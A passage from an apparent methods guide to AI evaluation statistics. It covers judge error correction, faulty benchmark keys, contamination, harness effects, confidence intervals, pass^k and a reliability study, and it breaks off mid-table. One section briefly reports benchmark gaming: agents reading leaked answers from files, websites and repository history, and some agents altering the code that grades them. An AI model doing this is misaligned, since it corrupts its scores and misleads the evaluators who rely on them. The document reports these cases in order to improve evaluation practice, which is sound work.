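The corrected score is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are estimates. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers, and its error rates are estimated from 100 answers that people marked right and 100 they marked wrong. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is about 80% ± 2.5 points for the raw score and, by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, about 81.25% ± 5.6 points for the corrected score.

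Evaluators should then check whether using the judge is better than relying on human marking alone. If people marked 200 randomly chosen test answers without the judge, the interval would be about 5.4 points either side, so the judge doesn't narrow the interval in this example. It would help if it marked far more answers or were more accurate. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough to beat human marking alone on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, but that a small model was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

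### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The formula is undefined when J is 0, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-random judging as one of its assumptions. When a judge is only slightly better than random, the formula magnifies errors in the observed score. If J is 0.1, an error of two points in the observed score becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected one. The formula can also give impossible values. With the specificity of 0.85 used above, an observed score of 10% would imply a true accuracy below zero, which probably means that the estimated error rates do not fit the test answers.

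The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. They may stay the same when the share of right answers changes, in which case the correction still works, but they may change when the answers become longer or come from another domain or model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied error rates from 164 pairs to 65,704 pairs and listed this assumption as a limitation.

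Fiedler tested what happens when a judge treats two models differently. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so the true gap between the two models is known. The figures below are Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
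| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models with the same error rates made the raw result worse, and the true difference lay well outside the confidence interval. Using separate error rates removed this false certainty, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ starts from the accuracy that people found in a sample of each model's answers and uses the judge's scores only to adjust it, so a poor judge has little influence. In biology, PPI++ gave the right sign but still exaggerated the lead.

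The mathematics result is more worrying in practice, because the warning signs were weak. The judge was moderately good for both models, and the difference in J between them could have been chance. The shared correction still produced a confident lead for the wrong model when the two were practically tied. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, and weakening the claim when those values are poor. This is sensible, but it requires paying people to mark some answers from every model compared.

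### Faulty answer keys

Every method so far treats the answer key or the human marks as correct. In τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask an agent to change bookings or pay refunds, and a program compares the agent's actions with a stored solution. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon found that 24 of the 50 airline tasks had ambiguous instructions or a stored solution that was wrong or broke the airline's policy.

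Rabanser and colleagues found much higher accuracy on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Calibration improved the most of the reliability measures, while discrimination and robustness changed little. To see why calibration improved, suppose an agent states 90% confidence on each of 50 tasks and gets 45 right, which makes it perfectly calibrated. If the answer key wrongly fails 15 of those 45, measured accuracy drops to 60% and the agent appears overconfident by 30 points. Evaluators should therefore check the key before concluding that a model is overconfident.

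Kirgis and colleagues independently audited the same 50 tasks. They searched the logs for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They then had two models review the failed runs, and checked each task by hand. They judged 25 tasks faulty. In one, the customer's reservation and the airline's database gave different dates for a flight.

Removing the faulty tasks, which made up exactly half the set, raised 13 agents' average pass^5 (the chance that all five runs succeed) from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents must therefore have averaged about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so those scores reflected errors in the tasks more than lack of ability.

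The two human audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64. The two reviewing models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged 23 and 24 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues rejected, but they also flagged about ten sound ones. Models are useful for finding suspect tasks, but a person should decide which to remove, ideally without seeing how removal would affect each evaluated model's rank.

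Benchmarks other than the airline tasks also contain errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined BIRD Mini-Dev, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries. The paper's tool flagged 274 of the 498 examples, and manual checks confirmed errors in 228, or 46% of the whole set. A model that solves the tasks honestly should score badly against such a key, so a nearly perfect score would suggest that the model had seen the key or tended to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

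### Leaked answers and contaminated training data

Agents that can open files and browse the web may find the answers during the test. GAIA is a benchmark of general research tasks that often require both. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three ways in which agents could get at its answers, which the researchers discovered by auditing their own test software:

- A file in the agent's working directory contained both the question and the correct answer. The software passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could open the whole file. The researchers removed the answer.
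- The full paths of attached files contained the name "gaia-benchmark", so an agent could work out which benchmark it was taking. The researchers removed the name from the paths.
- Websites hosted copies of the questions and answers, and in many cases agents went straight to one. The researchers blocked the common ones.

The third fix is incomplete because nobody can list every copy, and the whole web can't be blocked because many of the tasks require it. The audit also found faults that made agents look worse than they were. For instance, a missing software component made them fail every task with an Excel file.

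Kirgis and colleagues collected similar cases from other benchmarks. Agents in a cybersecurity test found the solutions in blog posts, and agents fixing software bugs found the corrected code in the project's history. Some agents altered the code that graded them. Scores would not reveal any of this, so the researchers argue that evaluators must read the logs of what the agents did. A GAIA score is supposed to predict performance on questions whose answers nobody has posted online, so it matters how an agent gets its answers. Some people object that any success should count, which is reasonable for a real task with no rule against looking things up.

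Contamination occurs before the test, when benchmark questions or answers enter a model's training data. The model may then recite an answer without web access or any suspicious action in the log. Outsiders rarely know what a company trained on, so the most practical check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. For example, models' scores dropped on new problems resembling GSM8K's.

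A model may score lower on new problems than on public ones because of contamination or because the new problems are harder. If a model scores 90% on 200 public problems and 78% on 200 new ones, the evaluator can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the public problems appeared. If the older model's score also drops by 12 points, the new problems are probably harder, but if it scores the same on both sets, contamination is the better explanation.

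Private test questions stay out of the training data as long as nobody publishes them, but a tester who runs a company's closed model normally has to send the questions to that company's servers. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs visual-puzzle benchmarks, reports commercial models' scores on a set that it calls semi-private. If a program runs offline, the tester doesn't have to send the questions to anyone. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all the winning entries in the foundation's 2026 competition can run offline, and that the best scored 91.25% on the private version of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

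Newly written test items protect against memorization only until people publish or reuse them. A company can also train a model on thousands of similar puzzles without seeing the private ones. In that case, a good score on the private puzzles rules out recitation of those items, but the model may still be relying on familiarity with that type of puzzle.

### The test setup can change the score

ARC-AGI-3, another ARC Prize benchmark, consists of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to explore, remember what happened and plan. The benchmark shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model.

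OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings enabled. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning between turns. The other, called compaction, condensed earlier material so that long games would fit within the model's input limit. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup.

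Later models showed the same effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With OpenAI's setup, it scored 99.9%, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

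| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Changing the setup made a difference of 37.2 points for GPT-6 Astra and 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while changing the model made a difference of at most 7.6 points. Anyone who compared the older model's 99.9% in one setup with the newer model's 70.3% in the other would wrongly conclude that the newer model was much worse. The two GPT-6 Astra runs also seem to have used different levels of reasoning effort, judging by an EconoTimes report of October 2026, so the setup may not account for all of the 37.2-point difference.

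Constantin's headline goes too far, since no setup can solve the games without a capable model. The score measures the model and the setup together. A standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, although it may suit some models better than others. The adapted setup is a better guide for customers who will use the same settings, because the standard score would underestimate the results they can get. The adapted score would mislead customers whose software discards the model's earlier reasoning.

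Smaller changes also affect results. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test in which installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%, and an analysis of SWE-bench in which better surrounding software raised it by up to 20%. In other cybersecurity tests, performance kept rising as agents used up to 50 million tokens, so a low token limit would have understated what they could do.

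### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to judge whether its conditions resemble the intended use. The report should state:

- the exact model version, the dates of the test and the reasoning-effort setting
- the full prompt, including any instructions that the surrounding software adds
- the tools, files and websites available to the model, and anything the tester blocked
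- how the model keeps or loses earlier material during a long task
- the limits on time, tokens and cost, and how many runs reached them
- the number of attempts per item, and whether the score uses one attempt, the average or the best
- the version of the benchmark, which items the tester removed and why, and whether the items were public before the model's training ended
- the marking method, with the judge's version, instructions, sensitivity and specificity if a model did the marking
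- how the tester counted refusals, crashes and answers in the wrong format

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so counting refusals as failures can make a low score misleading. Kirgis and colleagues describe a UK government evaluation of cyberattack skills that underestimated models for this reason. Testers can tell refusal from inability only by reading the logs. They should publish those logs, or give independent evaluators controlled access if publication would leak private questions.

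## How many tasks and how many runs are needed

A model that gets 10 of 12 radiology questions right might have a true accuracy of 60% or of 90%. An evaluator needs more questions to narrow that range. Running the same questions several times shows whether the model gets them right each time, but narrows the range much less.

### Uncertainty from few items

The usual error bar relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves a score. For an accuracy of p on n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If a model gets 10 of 12 items right, the standard error is √(0.833 × 0.167 ÷ 12) = 0.108, so the interval runs from 62% to an impossible 104%. A perfect score is a worse problem, because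 the standard error is then zero and the formula implies that the model never fails.

The Wilson interval has neither fault. It contains every true accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the true accuracy instead of the observed score. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 10 of 12 this is (0.993 ± 0.265) ÷ 1.320, or about 55% to 95%.

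The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval directly uses the probability of each possible number of successes. For 10 of 10, its lower end is the accuracy at which ten successes in a row would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving L¹⁰ = 0.025 gives L = 0.69, so a perfect score on ten questions is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 69%. The Wilson interval starts slightly higher, at 72%. The exact method guarantees that at least 95% of its intervals contain the true value, but they are usually wider than necessary.

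Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated test results with a known true accuracy. With 100 items, 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, were also too narrow. The Wilson interval performed well even with very few items, as did a Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test. For 10 correct answers out of 12, both intervals run from about 55% to 95%.

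In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the standard formula for benchmarks with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and works as well on large benchmarks, so evaluators may as well use it for benchmarks of any size.

| Result | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 83% | 55–95% |
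| 100 of 120 | 83% | 76–89% |
| 1,000 of 1,200 | 83% | 81–85% |

Halving the width of an uncertainty interval takes about four times as many items, and a broad evaluation needs that increase in every domain. For example, 27 domains with 120 items each come to 3,240 items, but the interval for each domain's accuracy is still about 13 points wide.

These intervals reflect only the chance variation in which items the evaluator drew. They assume a random sample and correct grading, so a convenience sample or a faulty answer key can put the true figure well outside them.

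### Items that share a source

The formulas also assume that items are independent. This is false for many benchmarks, which contain several questions about one document or many versions of one problem. If a model misunderstands the document, it may get all the questions about it wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

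design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per source. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0 when results on items from the same source are no more alike than results on items from different sources, and 1 when, for each source, the model gets the items all right or all wrong. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

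Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and generates many versions of each. The correlation was about 0.74 for the small model tested. A set of 100 problems, 10 from each of 10 templates, therefore has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66 and gives about as much information as 13 independent problems. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 problems in each of four ways and recorded how much the scores varied. The last column shows how often an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score.

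| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in all four cases, so a reader would have had no warning. Going from five to ten versions per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%, whereas adding new templates lowers it a great deal.

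Results on tasks from the same source are less correlated in other benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random. The correlation depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so the evaluator has to estimate it. Qiu recommends using earlier systems' results on the same benchmark or, if there are none, a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

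The evaluator can also adjust the standard error after the test. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of items from the same source. If scores on items from the same source tend to fall on the same side of the average, these terms are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the adjustment tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it increased the standard error by only 10%.

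This adjustment needs many sources, because it estimates the variation between sources from the test itself. Qiu tried a related method, resampling whole repositories, on sets of 40 SWE-bench tasks from a single repository. The intervals never contained the true score, because there was no second repository to compare with. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also failed on small sets, while a Bayesian method that modelled the groups did well. The Bayesian method had an advantage, because the simulated data came from the kind of model it assumed.

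### Comparing two models

When two models take the same test, the evaluator should compare them item by item. Suppose both attempt 100 programming tasks, with these results:

| | Model B succeeds | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A succeeds** | 70 | 10 |
| **Model A fails** | 2 | 18 |

Model A scores 80% on 100 tasks and Model B scores 72%. If the evaluator treats the scores as coming from separate tests, the standard error of the difference is √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.72 × 0.28/100) = 6.0 points. The 8-point lead then has a 95% margin of error of 11.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

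A paired analysis uses the difference on each task, which is +1 on the ten tasks that only A solved, −1 on the two that only B solved, and 0 on the other 88. The standard error of the average difference is 3.4 points, so A's lead is 8 points, give or take 6.6. The uncertainty falls because many tasks are easy for both models or hard for both, and those tasks no longer add noise. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance.

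When there are few disagreements, a simpler calculation avoids the bell curve. If the models were equally good, each of the 12 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one. The chance that either model would win at least ten of them is 3.9%, just under the customary 5% threshold. Readers cannot do either calculation from the two totals alone, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish the result for every item.

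The same arithmetic shows how many items a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d at the 5% threshold, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ d²

items, where V is the variance of the difference on a single item. If two models disagree on 12% of items, V is about 0.12. Detecting a gap of 10 points then takes about 90 items, and detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 1,050.

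In a slightly different example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items, and concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its own assumptions imply 1/12, which gives about 730 items. The general advice still holds, because real values of V differ by more than that between pairs of models.

### Many comparisons at once

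With a 5% significance threshold, two equally good models will appear to differ in one comparison out of twenty. If an evaluator compares them in 27 independent domains, the chance of no false alarm is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, so the chance of at least one is about 75%. A finding that one model is significantly better at pharmacology, for example, may be a false alarm.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 27 domains, the threshold becomes 5% ÷ 27 ≈ 0.19%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% even if the domains are related, but it requires much stronger evidence in each one. With 12 items per domain, one model would have to solve at least 11 that the other failed, with no items where the reverse happened, so a test of that size can hardly ever show which model is better in a given domain.

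The evaluator can instead plan one overall comparison in advance. Twenty-seven domains with 12 items each provide 324 items, enough to detect a gap of about 5 or 6 points between models that disagree on 12% of items. The evaluator can then treat differences in single domains as tentative and check them with new items in the few domains that matter most.

Counting the domains each model wins is a poor way to compare models, because it ignores how precise each result is. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 questions. It trails by 3.1 points on a programming benchmark of only 164 questions, and by 2.7 on a multilingual benchmark that repeats the same questions in several languages. Dreadnought wins on two of the three benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. Miller suggests that this favours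 Galleon. That goes rather far, because the programming and multilingual results are both compatible with a true Dreadnought lead of 6 points, so they leave open which model is better.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two models can both average 80% but differ in consistency. A steady model always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic model has an 80% chance of solving each task.

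The steady model solves the same 80% of tasks on every run, so its pass@3 (the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs) and its pass^3 (the share solved all three times) are both 80%. The erratic model fails all three runs on only 0.2³ = 0.8% of tasks, so its pass@3 is 99.2%. Its pass^3 is 0.8³ = 51.2%. The table also includes a mixed model, which always solves 60% of tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others on any run.

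| Model | Average accuracy | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mixed | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| Erratic | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |

If runs are independent, a model that averages 80% can have a pass^3 (the chance of solving a task in all three runs) anywhere from about 51% to 80%. It is 80% if the model always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, and about 51% if the model has an 80% chance of solving every task on each run. Pass^3 therefore can't be calculated from the average alone, and cubing the average gives only the lowest possible value.

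Pass@k is the relevant figure for a programmer who can test ten candidate solutions and keep one that works, and pass^k for a refund agent whose every decision takes effect. Either figure is uninformative without k, because pass@k rises as k increases and pass^k falls.

To estimate both, the evaluator runs each task n times and considers every group of k runs. Suppose a model succeeds in four of five runs. Those five runs contain ten groups of three. Four of the groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 40%. All ten contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. The evaluator then averages these estimates over tasks. Five runs give only a rough estimate for any single task, since even five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, but the average over a hundred tasks can be quite precise.

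Intervals for pass@k need extra care. Qiu found that widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect raised coverage to 93–98% for single-run accuracy on GSM-Symbolic sets with shared templates. The same correction gave only 76% coverage for pass@16 on sets made from ten templates, and Qiu recommends labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

### More tasks or more runs

An average score varies with which tasks the evaluator drew and with the model's results from run to run. Repeating runs reduces only the second source of noise. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average is (1/12 + 1/(6K)) ÷ n.

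Suppose the budget allows 1,000 runs. Running 1,000 tasks once gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while running 200 tasks five times gives 2.4. Adding tasks is therefore better than repeating them if the evaluator only wants average accuracy. If experts can write only 200 tasks, going from one run to five lowers the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.4, but no number of runs would lower it below 2.0. Treating five runs of 200 tasks as 1,000 independent results would give a false standard error of 1.6.

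Measuring consistency requires running the same task more than once, because a single run can't show whether the model's results vary. A reasonable design is to run a large set of tasks once and a random subset of them five or more times.

Some testers lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, to remove run-to-run variation. Miller advises against this unless the model will be used at the lower setting. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly at normal temperature and a 40% chance on another. At temperature zero, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. The runs would agree, but the tester would have measured different behaviour and may have increased the variation between tasks.

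### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues combined repeated runs with several other tests in one study. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, at three levels of difficulty, and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench.

| Condition | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
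| Repeated runs | Ran every task five times without changing anything |
| Paraphrased prompts | Had GPT-4o reword each instruction five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments |
| Injected faults | Made 20% of calls to tools and services hit a timeout, server error or similar fault |
| Changed interfaces | Renamed data fields, altered date and time formats and rearranged responses |
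| Stated confidence | Asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 |

GPT-4o also read the logs for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

The overall score is the average of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

Consistency averages three things: whether the runs agree on success or failure, how similar the agent's actions are, and how stable its use of time, money and tool calls is. The score for actions gives equal weight to the mix of actions and their order. Predictability is the Brier score, which compares stated confidence with results. Robustness averages three ratios, each capped at 1, for paraphrases, faults and changed interfaces. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when the instructions are reworded, the ratio for paraphrases is 0.90.

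The leading agent on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, for example, scored 0.82 for consistency, 0.84 for predictability and 0.94 for robustness, for an average of 0.87. This average does not include the severity of failures.

### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily across models spanning 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because τ-bench's airline tasks leave fewer ways to go wrong than GAIA's open-ended web research, although they do not rule out other causes.

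Agents often failed on tasks that they had solved in another run, so pass^k was well below pass@k. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy, and on τ-bench they were not clearly more consistent.

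On GAIA, consistency usually rose or fell steadily with task difficulty, rather than being lowest on tasks of middling difficulty, as one might expect if agents nearly always solve easy tasks and nearly always fail hard ones. The cost of a run was harder to predict on difficult tasks, where Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions.

Rewording the instructions separated the models far more than faults or changed interfaces did, but the fault test was mild. According to the study's pseudocode, the test software retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. All three retries fail only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so an uncorrected fault reaches the agent in about 2% of calls. The near-perfect scores therefore show that agents cope with occasional faults, but are little evidence of how they would handle a service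 that is down for an hour.

Recent models were better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Rule violations became rarer, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common kind.

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. On τ-bench the new models were slightly more reliable, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In late November 2026, Princeton University's tracker still covered the same 15 models and had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The study therefore doesn't show whether accuracy has still improved more than reliability in the newest models.

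### A mistake in the consistency score

The preprint scored outcome consistency with a faulty formula, and the mistake is easy to repeat. In the original version, given in Princeton's *Methodology*, the score for one task is

1 − s² ÷ [p(1 − p)]

where p is the share of runs that succeeded and s² is the sample variance, which divides the squared deviations by one less than the number of runs. Any negative result counts as 0.

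For a task with four successes in five runs, p is 0.8, so p(1 − p) is 0.16. The squared deviations add up to 0.8, and dividing by four gives s² = 0.20. The score is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.16 = −0.25, which becomes 0. Every other mixed result also gives −0.25, because with five runs the ratio of s² to p(1 − p) is always 5/4. The score was therefore 1 for tasks on which all runs agreed and 0 for all others. It measured the share of tasks with unanimous results, but it could not distinguish an agent that failed once from one that succeeded about half the time.

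The corrected score is (2p − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | Preprint formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The essential change is to the denominator, which is now 0.25, the largest variance that any success rate can produce. The score becomes 1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25, which simplifies to (2p − 1)². Princeton University's tracker lists the cause of the fault as dividing by four instead of five, but correcting that alone would make s² exactly equal to p(1 − p), so every mixed result would still score 0.

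The new formula tends to overstate consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a true 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.20, because five runs cannot split evenly between successes and failures. An agent with an 80% chance on every task will average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. The formula describes the observed runs, which is a defensible choice, but scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

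Four readers independently noticed the original error. Anyone designing a metric can catch this kind of error earlier by calculating the metric by hand for a few simple cases, such as five, four and three successes out of five, before applying it to real data.

### Objections to a single reliability score

A single overall score hides differences that matter to users. Two agents near the bottom of the tracker's leaderboard score 0.73 and 0.72 overall. The first scores 0.62 for predictability and 0.85 for robustness, while the second scores 0.46 and 0.95. The second agent copes better with reworded requests and faults, but its confidence predicts its mistakes much less accurately.

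The weights also affect the ranking. The leading agent beats the runner-up by 0.87 to 0.86, although the runner-up is better on consistency (0.84 against 0.82), robustness (0.95 against 0.94) and accuracy (79.0% against 74.6%). The leader ranks first only because it scores higher on predictability. A user who checks every answer and ignores stated confidence would reasonably prefer the runner-up. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the parts equally is a subjective choice, and they advise users to look at the parts that matter to them. For example, an auditor may want an agent to follow the same steps every time, while someone who only needs the right answer can leave that measure out.

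The total also depends on accuracy, although the researchers designed it to be as separate as possible. An agent that failed every task and always reported zero confidence would get perfect scores for outcome consistency and predictability. Among agents that sometimes succeed, the Brier score tends to be higher for more accurate ones. An agent that states the same, perfectly calibrated confidence on every task scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. A reliability score should therefore be reported with accuracy, and preferably pass^k as well.

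### Objections to the trend

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy relies on comparing two different scales. On the leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, but equal differences on the two scales don't represent equal improvements. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and was already close to its maximum for most models, so that third could increase only slightly. The reliability score may rise only a little even when one part of it improves a lot.

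Some of the newer models' inconsistency may also come from random sampling that older models did not have. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but several of the newest models are reasoning models, which do not offer that setting and ran with their defaults.

The 26 τ-bench tasks give only an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If an agent solves 21 of them, the Wilson interval runs from 62% to 91%. Running each task five times reduces the effect of chance in single runs, but the sample is still 26 tasks. The study's error bars show one standard error, a range that contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

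Two benchmarks are too few to establish a general rate of progress, particularly when one shows moderate gains and the other almost none. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the narrow coverage, and they used only one set of surrounding software for each benchmark. Different benchmarks could have produced a steeper trend or none at all. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that, on these tasks, several models improved more in accuracy than in dependability. That is enough reason for a buyer to measure consistency and robustness on its own tasks each time it changes models.

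## Changing the question and adding irrelevant information

Evaluators measure robustness with variation tests, which change a question in a way that should not affect whether a model answers correctly. These tests are simple to run but easy to misinterpret, because a seemingly harmless change can make a question harder or give it a second reasonable answer.

### Building a variation test

The evaluator first chooses what kind of change to make. Some changes, such as rewording the instructions or adding an unrelated sentence, should not affect the answer. Others, such as replacing the numbers in an arithmetic problem, change the answer but should not change the method. For the first kind, the law firm that wants to find missing clauses could attach an old email about parking to a contract. For the second, it could remove a different required clause from the same contract.

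The evaluator then has to check that the change has only the intended effect. Software can do part of this. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used a program to confirm that each of its templates for school mathematics problems gave the right answer with the original numbers. The researchers also read ten generated versions of every template, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. That last check is worth copying, since a question that every model gets wrong is often faulty. But software can't establish that an added sentence is irrelevant, so a person has to read it, preferably before seeing how the models answered.

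Next, the evaluator runs the original and the variant several times each, with the same settings and tools, and compares the results item by item.

### Counting the results that changed

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 78 correctly after the evaluator rewords them all.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 68 | 12 |
| **Wrong before** | 10 | 10 |

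The model missed 12 items it had answered correctly before and correctly answered 10 it had missed, so 22 results changed. The accuracy ratio, 78 ÷ 80 = 0.975, looks robust because these losses and gains nearly cancel. The average effect is also uncertain. By the paired method used for comparing two models, the drop is 2 points, give or take about 9.

The 22 changes are hard to interpret without repeated runs of the original. Suppose a model always gets 60 of the questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 40. It averages 80%, and about 20 of its results will differ between any two runs of the same questions, so the rewording had almost no effect. If a model instead gives the same results on every run of the original, all 22 changes are due to the rewording.

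The evaluator can separate the two effects by calculating d, the share of items on which two runs disagree:

effect of rewording = d(original, reworded) − ½ [d(original, original) + d(reworded, reworded)]

If the model's chance of success on an item is p before rewording and q after, an original run and a reworded run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two original runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two reworded runs with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these last two probabilities from the first leaves (p − q)², so averaging the result over items gives the average squared change in the chance of success.

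If repeated runs of the same version disagree on 20% of items, for both the original and the reworded version, the effect is 22% − 20% = 2%. If they disagree on only 4% of items for the original and 6% for the reworded version, the average is 5% and the effect is 22% − 5% = 17%. Switching 17 of the 100 items between certain success and certain failure would produce an effect of the same size. One pair of runs gives only a rough estimate, so the evaluator should average d over all available pairs.

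An average can stay flat while many individual results change. A refund agent with a ratio of 0.975 may still refuse some customers because of how they phrased the request. Gains and losses also cancelled out in the Princeton researchers' accuracy ratio for reworded instructions.

### New names and numbers

The best-known variation test is now mainly of historical interest, but the debate about it covers most of the ways such a test can go wrong. For this test, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and ran 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. For another set, GSM-NoOp, they added to each problem a clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer.

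The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview were early reasoning models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
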